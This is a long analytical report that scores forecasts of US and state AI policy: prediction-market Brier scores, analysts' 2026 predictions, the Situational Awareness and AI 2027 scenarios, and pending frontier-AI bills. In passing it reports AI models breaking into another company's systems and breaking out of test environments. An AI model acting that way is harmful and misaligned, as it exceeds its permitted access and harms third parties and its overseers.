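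The insiders correctly predicted that the moratorium would be dropped, but were wrong about how. Scores don't reflect a forecaster's reasoning, so someone who gave the moratorium a 10 percent chance because of the Byrd rule gets the same score as someone who gave it 10 percent because they expected Republican senators to revolt, even though only the second person's reasoning is useful for predicting the next attempt.

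SB 53, the pared-back successor to SB 1047, became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The closest market with dated odds is Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?*, which any law focused on AI safety could satisfy. It stood at 51 percent in January, when it had ten traders, and at 47 percent on 8 June. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) notes that SB 53 built on a report published in June by a state working group, so the 8 June price may not reflect the most important news.

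The two prediction markets on New York's RAISE Act both became less accurate as the governor's decision approached. The legislature had passed the bill in June 2025. On 6 December, Manifold's *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026* put the chance of it becoming law by the new year at 70 percent. By 16 December the chance had fallen to 43 percent, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December.

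Traders had two reasons to sell. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes Hochul's proposed amendments as a "complete rewrite", and she and the legislators had seemed to reach a stalemate over them. On 11 December the market's creator also announced that a near-verbatim copy of SB 53 would not count as the RAISE Act becoming law. The stalemate probably mattered more, because Manifold's *New York State RAISE Act becomes law?* (2025) had no rule about copies and still fell from 60 percent at the end of October to 49 percent on 15 December.

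| Market | Date | Days before the decision | Chance of becoming law | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 20 September 2024 | 9 | 26% | No | 0.07 |
| California AI safety bill | 31 January 2025 | 241 | 51% | Yes | 0.24 |
| California AI safety bill | 8 June 2025 | 113 | 47% | Yes | 0.28 |
| RAISE Act, status | 2 August 2025 | 139 | 63% | Yes | 0.14 |
| RAISE Act, status | 6 December 2025 | 13 | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
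| RAISE Act, status | 16 December 2025 | 3 | 43% | Yes | 0.32 |
| RAISE Act, signature | 16 August 2025 | 125 | 59% | Yes | 0.17 |
| RAISE Act, signature | 30 October 2025 | 50 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| RAISE Act, signature | 15 December 2025 | 4 | 49% | Yes | 0.26 |

Using the last price for each bill, and the status market for the RAISE Act, the markets' average Brier score is 0.22. That is only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by forecasting 50 percent every time. Using the earliest price for each bill, the average improves to 0.15. Forecasts normally get better as a deadline approaches, but these got worse because prices for New York's RAISE Act moved the wrong way in a single week.

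Hochul's signature didn't settle how the status market should resolve. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that lobbyists had brought the bill closer to SB 53, while its sponsors had won back some stricter reporting rules. The market's creator thought it was unclear whether this was still the same bill. He sold his own position and asked Claude and ChatGPT to compare the texts. Both answered that it was the same bill, and he resolved the market accordingly on 9 January. The last price before that, three weeks after the signing, was only 90 percent.

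### Too much change, too little, or bad timing

Nine of the State of AI Report's twelve forecasts about governments predicted that some authority would take a new step. One was right, four were partly right and four were wrong. The other three predicted a stalled or softened outcome and did better, with two right and one partly right. These results suggest that forecasters may expect too much change within a year. A RAND crowd forecast from May 2025 also fits this pattern, giving a 55 percent chance of new federal export controls that never came, though the same crowd was rightly sceptical about a federal AI statute.

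The nine forecasts are only weak evidence that the publisher forecasts poorly, because it deliberately picks unlikely events. If it privately gave each a 15 percent chance, it should have expected about one of the nine to come true, as happened. The low hit rate does show that readers shouldn't take such a prediction to mean "more likely than not".

Traders could also have expected too little regulation, and the state bills are the obvious place to check. The last prices for the three bills implied that 1.16 would become law on average, and two did. If the bills were independent, two or more would become law about a third of the time at those prices, so this is no evidence that traders underestimated the states. Three bills are also far too few to test calibration, and they weren't really independent, since SB 53 reworked SB 1047 and the RAISE Act ended up resembling SB 53.

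Forecasters can also expect too little by not thinking of an event at all. A hit rate doesn't count these omissions, so a publisher can get most of its predictions right and still miss the main events. The State of AI Report's 2024 list did not forecast a state law on frontier models, and California enacted one within the year. The 2025 list did not mention the federal review of new models or a directive that would take one offline. Such omissions seem at least as serious as overestimating change, but measuring them would require a list of important government actions compiled independently of the forecasts.

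The publisher attributes its misses to bad timing. The best example is the 2018 forecast about Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers, which was a miss in 2019, though chips were at the centre of US export controls by 2022. Someone who expected California to regulate frontier developers in 2024 was also early, by exactly a year, and the law that passed was weaker than SB 1047. The moratorium's supporters lost in July 2025 but got a much weaker measure that December, an executive order against state laws.

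Governments are paying more and more attention to AI this decade, so nearly any failed forecast of regulation can look as if it was merely early. That makes it hard to conclude from the misses that forecasters get the direction right and the date wrong. Of the four missed forecasts about governments, the chipmaker one is the only one that the publisher says later events confirmed. A fair test would regrade every miss against its original wording after a fixed period, say three years, and record which hits had since been reversed, neither of which the scorecard does.

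A comparison of two groups of forecasts needs about 58 in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between true hit rates of 25 and 50 percent. The State of AI Report has published twelve forecasts about governments in eight editions, so at that pace it would need about 30 more years to reach 58.

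## How analysts' predictions and scenarios compare with events

Few published predictions about AI policy are scored. Consultancies, think tanks, academics and campaigners write outlooks every winter, and a few authors have written year-by-year scenarios about AI and governments. These texts rarely state probabilities, and few people check them later.

### Predictions for 2026

*Expert Predictions on What's at Stake in AI Policy in 2026* (Branch and Beller, 2026) collects the views of eleven experts, several of them from groups that campaign for regulation. The law and security site Just Security also published a collection. McGuire, Duffy and colleagues wrote *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* as fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations. On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from Lawfare and the University of Texas, Chilson, Frazier and colleagues (2025) ended their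 review of 2025 with predictions. Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* lays out a political timetable, and *AI Policy 2026 Preview* is an outlook for investors by the consultancy Capstone.

Knowing how the year went could bias the scoring of old predictions, so the criteria come first. This section covers claims about what governments would do in 2026 about frontier models, or about state AI laws and attempts to override them. A claim is right if events up to 6 December fit its wording, wrong if they contradict it, partly right if only some of it came true, and too vague if almost any course of events would have fitted. A claim about a court ruling is undecided until the court rules.

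| Subject | Forecaster | Prediction | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Capstone | Probably no AI legislation, including preemption | Right so far |
| Congress | Rozenshtein, podcast host | No federal preemption | Right so far |
| Congress | Leicht | Deadlock until the midterms | Right |
| Congress | Ramzanali, Vanderbilt | A bill that "feels responsive to a crisis" becomes law | Too vague |
| White House | Capstone | A "hands-off regulatory posture" | Wrong |
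| White House | Leicht | Little policy before the midterms except lawsuits over the December order | Wrong |
| White House and states | Just Security contributor | "More of the same": states act and Washington doesn't | Partly right |
| States | Fazlullah, Common Sense Media | Many states keep legislating despite the order | Right |
| States | Rozenshtein | More state rules, in "bits and pieces" | Right |
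| States | Capstone | States concentrate on narrow subjects such as healthcare and employment | Partly right |
| Courts | Capstone | Courts strike down the order against state laws | Undecided |
| Courts | Rozenshtein | Courts block the order's funding conditions | Undecided |
| International | Horowitz, CFR | No large binding agreement on AI | Right so far |
| International | Rotenberg, Center for AI and Digital Policy | A year of enforcement and "red lines" | Too vague |

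None of these forecasts included a percentage, so they have no Brier scores. Judging by the marks, analysts were right about Congress, though those forecasts were easy to make. Only two forecasters clearly made the mistake of expecting a hands-off White House.

Someone who had predicted every year since ChatGPT's release that Congress would pass no law on frontier models would have been right every time.

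On the podcast, Rozenshtein offered two explanations for the lack of federal legislation. Congress might be too dysfunctional to act, or its leaders might be content with light regulation. He favoured the second, and Chilson agreed, pointing out that Congress had acted on deepfake pornography, where members broadly agreed on the problem. Leicht thought Democrats would wait because they could probably get the same law on better terms after the midterms. Of the three explanations, contentment with light regulation fits the events of summer 2026 least well. Members introduced bills within days of OpenAI's disclosure, which they had no need to do if they were content, but Congress passed none of them. Dysfunction and Democrats' waiting both remain plausible, and they have different implications for the next Congress.

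### The hands-off White House

Capstone's forecast held up fairly well for about five months. Capstone could defend it even after June, because developers can decline the federal review and Trump said in September that AI companies should police themselves. But Capstone also wrote that it did not expect federal AI regulation in 2026, and a licence requirement that threatens criminal penalties and leads a company to switch off two models worldwide is regulation in any ordinary sense.

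The Defense Department was also interventionist: it wanted to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk." BISI's *OpenAI-DoW Deal* notes that the government had previously used that label only against foreign adversaries such as Huawei.

Leicht's best guess, in an essay mostly about Congress, was that "not much else will happen in policy until the midterms". He was right if "policy" means legislation, but if it includes executive action, he failed to predict the June order, the Anthropic directive and the September accord, all of which came before the vote.

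The more interesting mistake is that Capstone, Leicht, Branch and Beller's experts, and the podcast's speakers never suggested that the administration might restrict a model. Trump had just signed an order against state AI laws, or was about to, so they discussed the White House mainly as a party to that fight. Even in its chapter on export controls, Capstone predicted looser limits on chip sales and slower rulemaking. Six months later the Commerce Department used export law, without any rulemaking, against an American company's chatbot.

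Two predictions came close to what happened. McGuire, one of the CFR fellows, wrote that the administration would have to decide whether to seek a global "nonproliferation framework" for extremely advanced AI capabilities. Adam Billen of the advocacy group Encode expected frontier models to keep improving at hacking but thought most people wouldn't pay attention. The models did improve, and officials followed their progress closely.

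Unlike forecasts that expected restraint, the law firm Mintz's *2026 Policy Outlook* predicted "an assertive use of executive orders and agency action", which describes 2026 well. But the outlook was about preemption, chips and trade, so it prepared readers for an active White House but not for one that might take a model offline.

### States and Europe

Forecasts about state legislation were generally accurate, but less so on frontier law. By mid-2026, 29 states had passed an AI law, so the December order hadn't stopped them. Capstone expected narrow bills, and James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator on the podcast, expected rules for chatbots and particular industries. Those predictions may fit most state bills, but they don't fit Illinois' audit law for frontier developers.

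Some of the best predictions were about local politics. Chilson said that fights over AI in 2026 would largely be about construction and energy, and the summer's protests against data centres supported his prediction. In Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026*, Hashim wrote that the industry's main political fund would not get the friendly Congress it wanted from the midterms. That looks right, since the Democrats won both chambers.

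Analysts said little about Europe's rules for frontier models. Duffy, another CFR fellow, wrote that the AI Act's high-risk rules would take full effect in August 2026, although the Commission had already proposed postponing them. Whittaker, in *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead*, described the mood in Brussels more accurately when she wrote that Europe was rethinking its "once-aggressive regulatory posture". Duffy didn't mention that the Commission was also due to gain the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models that August, which matters far more to a frontier developer than the high-risk rules do.

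### Two scenarios

In "IV. The Project", part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He didn't think this required outright nationalisation. The labs might instead work for the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

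*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a more detailed story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research. The American government has a small role for most of the story up to the end of 2026. OpenBrain assures officials that its model will refuse to help terrorists, and they take no action. In late 2026 the Defense Department quietly starts hiring the company for cyber work, data analysis and research. The government makes its large decisions in 2027, when senior defence officials help decide whether OpenBrain should slow down. The story then splits into two endings. In the ending where OpenBrain slows down, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to shut down OpenBrain's American rivals and transfer most of their computing power to OpenBrain.

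| By the end of 2026 | *Situational Awareness* | *AI 2027* | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington's mood | Turns sombre in about 2026 or 2027 | No general alarm yet | Alarm over hacking, alongside celebration of "super intelligence" |
| Ties to the military | A government project may be starting | Defense Department hires the leading lab | OpenAI made a Pentagon deal by March |
| Structure of the industry | Labs may be starting to merge | Labs stay separate | Labs stayed separate |
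| Government limits on a release | None described | None | Two models offline after a federal directive |
| China | Probably has a large state-backed effort | Begins to nationalise AI research | No public sign of a forced merger |

Aschenbrenner was most accurate about what would make officials act. He expected "genuinely terrifying demonstrations", such as AI autonomously hacking critical systems. The June order came after a model showed hacking abilities, and in July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, although these are not critical infrastructure.

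Aschenbrenner predicted technology much better than he predicted what officials would do. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked his essays against events up to 21 May 2026 and found that most of the technology predictions had come true or were on track, but most of the political ones had not. The AI labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, democracies had not formed a coalition, and export controls had loosened. Dubach calls the political verdict provisional because some deadlines run to 2028 or later.

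Dubach's check came twelve days before the June order. Since then the government has become far more involved, but mostly through measures Aschenbrenner had dismissed. The first binding federal act on a frontier model was a licence requirement. Aschenbrenner had called licensing and safety standards for frontier AI a "category error" because he thought the government would take charge of development itself.

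*AI 2027* underestimated how quickly the government would become involved with frontier AI in 2026. In the scenario, OpenBrain withholds a dangerous model from the public in January 2027, 21 months after the scenario's publication. Anthropic withheld Mythos only 12 months after publication, and OpenAI's Pentagon deal also came well before its equivalent in the scenario. More importantly, the scenario's officials learn about dangerous models in private, whereas in 2026 officials learned about one from a public announcement and reacted to another that was already on sale.

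### The scenario authors' own assessments

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario's numerical predictions with the data. In February they estimated that AI was progressing at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, so each year in the scenario would take about 18 months. By July their preliminary estimate was 75 percent, or 16 months. Revenue had grown slightly faster than they predicted, but scores on a coding benchmark had risen more slowly. They also judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace, but these covered 2025, when the government in the scenario does very little.

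The title of AI 2027 has caused confusion about what its authors predicted. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their *modal* (single most likely) year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5 percent chance before 2027, 20 percent in 2027 and smaller chances in each of many later years. The most likely year is 2027, but there is a 75 percent chance that AGI comes later. Readers who treat the scenario's dates as the authors' central estimates will think they expected its events earlier than they did.

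Kokotajlo and his colleagues then moved their forecasts closer to the scenario. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a leading company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, the team's dates were slightly earlier again (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). On 30 September, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that he saw about a 50 percent chance of AI automating the whole research process by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

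Kokotajlo also made one impressive prediction about government policy. His 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips more than a year before the United States introduced them in October 2022. He looks back on the essay in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The *AI 2027* team lists the export controls prediction among the essay's successes but admits that the essay got many other things wrong.

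### Whether faster AI progress explains the policy misses

Todd's October review suggests that analysts may have underestimated how much the government would do because they expected AI to improve slowly.

Forecasters made large errors about AI. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected that by the end of the year AI could complete coding tasks that take a person three hours, with an 80% success rate, but it could do so by April. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one in September 2026. Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, as what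 they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports smaller errors for the year before. The median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. The clear exception was Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. This matters for policy because hacking is the ability that alarmed officials in 2026. If analysts had known in December 2025 what Mythos would be able to do, they would probably have given federal action a higher chance.

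But expecting slow AI progress can't be the whole explanation. McGuire thought that 2026 might bring an "AI takeoff" and that models would carry out week-long projects on their own, yet he didn't predict a restriction on an American model. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, but it also predicted that the government would step in later than it actually did.

Predictions about Congress are further evidence that underestimating AI did not cause analysts' errors in predicting policy. If it had, they should also have underestimated how much Congress would do, but Congress passed as little legislation on frontier models as they expected.

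An example with made-up numbers shows how the two kinds of error combine. Suppose an analyst in December 2025 gave a 20 percent chance that a model with Mythos-like hacking skills would appear in 2026, a 30 percent chance of a binding federal restriction if one did, and a 2 percent chance of a restriction otherwise. The overall chance of a restriction is then 7.6 percent (0.20 × 30 + 0.80 × 2). Knowing that the model would appear would have improved the forecast to 30 percent, but a restriction would still have been less likely than not. To go higher, the analyst would have needed to know something about Lutnick, export law and the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

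Underestimating AI probably explains part of why analysts were surprised that Washington acted in 2026, but it doesn't explain why they failed to foresee how Washington would act.

### Clients, causes and audiences

Some published predictions aren't really forecasts. The think tank ITIF introduces its *Top 10 Tech Policy Pronouncements, Prognostications, and Questions for 2026* (2026) by describing some of the items as "strong hunches" and others as "strong preferences". The first item is a call for people to concede that attempts to break up large technology companies were misguided, which no event in 2026 could prove right or wrong.

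Branch and Beller work for Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and several of their contributors shift from predicting what Congress will do to saying what it should do. A lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union, for example, predicted that Congress would "perhaps" pass technology legislation, then listed the bills it should pass. Such a list helps predict what a campaign will push for, but it is weak evidence of what Congress will pass.

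On the podcast, Maroney predicted state bills on chatbots, particular industries and disclosure, then described his own forthcoming bill, which covered chatbots, employment decisions and possibly disclosure of AI pricing. As a legislator, he has inside knowledge of what legislators are planning and some power to make his prediction come true, but he also has a reason to describe his own agenda as the trend.

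Capstone's clients need to know which shares will rise or fall, so its preview names winners and losers for each forecast, such as Microsoft and Workday. This gives Capstone a reason to be accurate, because clients who lose money may leave. Writing for investors also affects which subjects Capstone covers. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when it wrote the preview, so a restriction on one of their models was not an obvious subject. Law firms, by contrast, have a reason to predict a busy year, because clients who fear new rules buy legal advice. Mintz predicted a busy year despite having this incentive, and it was right.

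Funding can also be a reason to trust a forecast. Fathom, the nonprofit behind *Forecasting AI Policy in 2026*, takes money from philanthropists and none from corporations, including AI labs. That removes one source of bias, but philanthropists can have strong views on AI too. Analysts' affiliations also change. Rozenshtein introduced himself on the podcast as a law professor, and Lawfare now lists him as a member of Anthropic's technical staff, on leave from his university.

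Scenario writers have stakes in their predictions. According to the notes site mythos.one, Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund alongside his essays, based on their investment claims and starting with roughly $225 million. The fund gives him a strong incentive to be right about chips and electricity, the part of the essays that has held up best, but much less incentive to be right about the labs merging. He says his main claim about the government project is descriptive, but he also calls the project "the only sane" option, which makes his forecast hard to separate from his argument for the project.

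The *AI 2027* team says its goal is predictive accuracy and has planned prizes for the best alternative scenarios. It also publishes proposals for regulating AI. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* criticizes the scenario as a variation on an OpenAI business plan, because in it the government gives the leading company its rivals' staff and hardware. That reading seems strained, since Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, resigned from OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, and told the Senate so. Gyges's better point is that a vivid story about one government response can make officials more likely to consider it.

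Analysts' main error of 2026 was failing to predict that Washington would restrain frontier developers. Wishful thinking doesn't explain it, because Branch and Beller's contributors from groups that campaign for AI safeguards had good reason to hope for such restraint and didn't predict it either.

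## What is forecast for frontier models from 2027

Forecasters have more evidence for 2027 than they had for 2026. Members of Congress have drafted bills that would let the government stop a dangerous model, and Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Prediction market prices are less useful, because the four main questions on a federal AI rule in 2026 all expire on 31 December.

### The federal bills

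| Bill | Sponsors and stage | Main requirement | Who checks the models | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D); draft, June 2026 | Published safety frameworks | Licensed private auditors | Many overridden for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (D); outlined in November | Audits, without binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | Stronger ones stay |
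| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D); December | Federal approval before release | Independent organisations | Stronger ones stay |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs and Beyer (D), Maloy (R); draft, December | Government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the companies | Stronger ones stay |

The Great American AI Act would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, into law. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) puts CAISI's funding at $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework, issue a safety report before each new frontier model and report accidents, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. CAISI's own standards would be voluntary. Bullock, in *Congress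 Should Do Something* (July 2026), called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought that its override of state laws made it harmful on balance.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the first version on 23 July. Under it, a new under secretary of commerce would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the auditors (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The under secretary would have 180 days to make each of three sets of rules, which is optimistic if the critical essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* is right. The commerce secretary could order a developer to suspend a model, even one that only the developer's own staff use.

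The July version also barred states from passing new laws on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision, outlined on 19 November, turns the federal rules into a minimum that states can exceed. It adds a category of catastrophic risk from *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems train their own more powerful successors without human involvement. Obernolte has not put his name to the revised bill.

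In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three newer bills, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They write that the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before any advanced model's release, would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That claim is too strong, because the administration has compelled one company once and otherwise relied on requests. A licensing statute would replace those requests with a duty on every developer.

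The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three and the only one that limits how fast models may improve. CAISI could make companies set and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or limit what goes into developing a model. Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs such as computing power would probably be easier to enforce than a limit on capability growth, because officials can count chips more easily than they can agree on how capable a model is.

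SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would seem to cover July's attack on Hugging Face. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs, one of the sponsors, cited models that break out of test environments and hack other companies. According to the release, the legislation would also include civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

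The emergency power would start almost at once, but most of SAFE's other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, so if the bill were signed after 20 July 2027, the next president would be in office when those measures started.

Other proposals are further from the centre. Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September to ban artificial superintelligence. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were also working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Those talks had stalled by the end of the month.

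### From bill to law

The sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, but the committees look fairly friendly. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is in line to chair it and published six principles for governing frontier AI in October. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee until January, has said he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). House committees cleared 11 AI bills last summer, and those bills stalled only after that.

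In the Senate, Democrats will have at most 56 seats, so they will need at least four Republicans to end debate, plus one more for every Democrat who objects.

A divided Senate can still pass a bill with votes from both parties, as it did in November with a bill to speed up permits for energy projects. That bill passed the Senate 62 to 33 and the House 249 to 176 on 1 December, according to News From The States' *US House clears bill to streamline federal environmental permitting* (2026), and Trump signed it two days later. But Trump wanted to sign that bill, and his party ran the Senate and needed Democratic votes only to complete its majority. In 2027 Democrats will have to find Republican votes for a bill that Trump may not want.

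If both chambers pass the same text, the president can sign or veto it. If the president does neither, it becomes law after ten days, not counting Sundays, provided Congress is still in session. Congress is unlikely to override a veto, since that would take at least 11 Republican senators.

The following steps illustrate how a federal statute that places binding safety duties on frontier developers could become law before the new Congress ends on 3 January 2029. The percentages are assumptions, and each is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

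| Step | Assumed chance | Overall chance if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Committees in both chambers approve a frontier bill | 80% | 23% |
| The House passes it | 85% | 22% |
| The Senate finds 60 votes | 40% | 46% |
| Both chambers agree on one text | 85% | 22% |
| The president lets it become law | 80% | 23% |
| All five | 18% | |

The Senate step matters most because it is the least likely. If it were certain, the overall chance would rise from 18 to 46 percent, while making any other step certain would add only four or five points.

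This answer is incomplete, though, because the Senate vote and the president's decision depend on each other. Republican senators are much more likely to support a bill that Trump has endorsed. Suppose there is a 45 percent chance that he backs a bill. If he does, the Senate finds 60 votes 70 percent of the time and he signs 95 percent of the time. If he doesn't, the figures are 15 and 20 percent. With the other three steps unchanged:

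P(law if Trump backs it) = 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.70 × 0.95 = 38 percent

P(law if he doesn't) = 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.15 × 0.20 = 2 percent

P(law) = 0.45 × 38 + 0.55 × 2 = 18 percent

The total is the same as before, but nearly all of it now comes from the case in which Trump supports the bill. A forecaster with limited time should probably study what the White House wants rather than count committee seats.

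The chain also assumes that a frontier bill travels alone and not inside the yearly defence bill.

### Whether Congress will act early

The best evidence for early action is that leading Democrats are competing over it. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for Senate majority leader, has proposed a plan that includes mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He was answering a letter in which the Office of Sen. Hickenlooper (2026) asked the next leader for a "day-one plan" on AI and suggested that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement. Candidates make promises they can't keep, but frontier AI is an unusual issue for a leadership race.

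Some Republicans are also interested. Celeste Maloy of Utah is a sponsor of SAFE, and Nathaniel Moran, who co-wrote the Kill Switch Act, argues that his party needs AI safeguards to win in 2028.

However, the Senate talks failed in September even though the summer's incidents were recent. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. Some of the obstacles ended with the election, but others will get worse because Democrats now have several rival bills and, with their new majority, many other priorities. Hickenlooper and Van Hollen want a new committee on AI, which could focus attention on the subject but would first need members, staff and an agreement with the existing committees about who does what.

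Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, argue for optimism but call the prospects for federal legislation "grim" if there are only a few months to act. They also say the odds are "far from zero", but this can't be scored because most people would accept that phrase for anything between 3 and 30 percent. The statistician Nate Silver, whom they quote, predicted with "medium confidence" that one major AI disruption to banking or aviation would quickly change what is politically possible. His forecast can't be scored either, because it is conditional and gives no number or deadline.

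Timing matters a lot for any question that ends in 2027. The 118th Congress passed only 12 percent of its laws in its first year. If a frontier statute had an 18 percent chance of passing over two years and followed that pattern, its chance of passing in 2027 would be about 2 percent. This is probably too low for a subject that gets so much attention, but a forecaster who gives 2027 half of the two-year probability needs a reason to think this bill will be unusually fast.

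The safety researcher Paul Christiano, also quoted by Hashim and colleagues, estimates a roughly one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. If he is right, the chance that it arrives before most of SAFE takes effect is at least that high, even if Congress passed the bill tomorrow.

### The probabilities on record

| Event | Probability | Source and date | If only time had passed since |
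|---|---|---|---|
| The US mandates safety checks on AI before 20 January 2029 | 35% | Metaculus, August 2025 | 23% |
| The US, UK or EU restricts an initial public release on safety grounds by 2030 | 50% | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | see Expert panels and surveys |
| The US and China reach an agreement on AI by 2030 | 16% | Metaculus, October 2025 | 12–13% |

The last column adjusts only for the passage of time. It assumes a constant hazard rate and no qualifying event up to 6 December 2026.

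The 35 percent forecast for safety checks is the most useful starting point for US policy, but Metaculus users gave it before Mythos existed, before the Commerce Department had ever taken a model offline, and while Republicans controlled Congress. All three changes should push the estimate up from 23 percent. How far is a matter of judgement and depends a good deal on whether mandatory checks by a private auditor would count. The revised FRONTIER Act relies on such auditors, while SAFE has the government test models directly.

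Licensing is a narrower event than mandatory testing, which is narrower than "a federal statute on frontier AI". A law that only required developers to publish safety frameworks would count as such a statute, and it would be the easiest to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus on that kind of rule. To continue the illustration above, if a binding statute has an 18 percent chance of passing and one in four such statutes would require approval before release, the chance of licensing is 4.5 percent.

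The 2026 markets give no usable probability for a binding successor to the September accord. There are at least three routes to one. Congress could pass a statute, which would require all the steps just described. An agency could issue a rule, but it would face the same doubts about its authority as Lutnick did. Or the president could tell agencies to buy AI only from companies that meet the accord's terms. This last route is the quickest and most likely because it doesn't require a vote. But it would bind companies only by contract, and only if they want federal business, so a forecasting question about a "binding" accord should specify whether it counts.

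The accord's deadlines will provide the first evidence of whether the voluntary approach works. Supporters of a law can point to any company that has not hired its auditor by 31 December, while the White House can say the approach works if all six comply.

### State laws and preemption

Within six months, Congress has moved away from preempting state laws. The June draft would have overridden many state laws for three years. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), these could have included three laws on frontier developers. The July bill would have barred new state laws on certain subjects. The three bills of November and December would leave stronger state laws in force.

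Federal preemption of state laws is still possible. Democrats wrote most of the newer bills, and they will need votes from Republican senators. Preemption is the obvious thing to offer them, as in September's Senate draft. But in their letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies included a federal floor that states could exceed among their minimum terms.

It isn't clear how many Republican votes preemption would buy anyway. The conservative Texas Republican Chip Roy called it a "non-starter" in June, Maloy praised SAFE for leaving room for Utah's own safeguards, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium in 2025. So the probability of preemption can't be much higher than the probability of a federal statute, and it could be a good deal lower. (More lawsuits under the December 2025 order are likely enough.)

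New state laws are a safer forecast. On 18 November California published a report, commissioned by Governor Newsom, which recommends that the state be able to cap recursive self-improvement, order emergency shutdowns and place independent monitors in AI labs. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said the next day that he would work with the legislature from January to carry out the recommendations. His support matters because SB 1047 failed when it was vetoed, but his statement does not commit him to signing any bill that results.

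Hashim and colleagues think it "very possible" that California could introduce and pass such a law early in 2027. That would be faster than the usual schedule. Newsom decided on both SB 1047 and SB 53 on 29 September, after the legislature had finished for the year, and ordinary California laws take effect on the following 1 January. On that schedule, a new frontier law would be signed in the autumn of 2027 and apply from 2028. The legislature can make a bill take effect immediately, but only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

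The chance that some state strengthens its frontier rules during 2027 seems well above 50%. The chance that California has a cap on self-improvement in force by the summer is much lower, though news reports would describe both events as California regulating AI.

### The European Union

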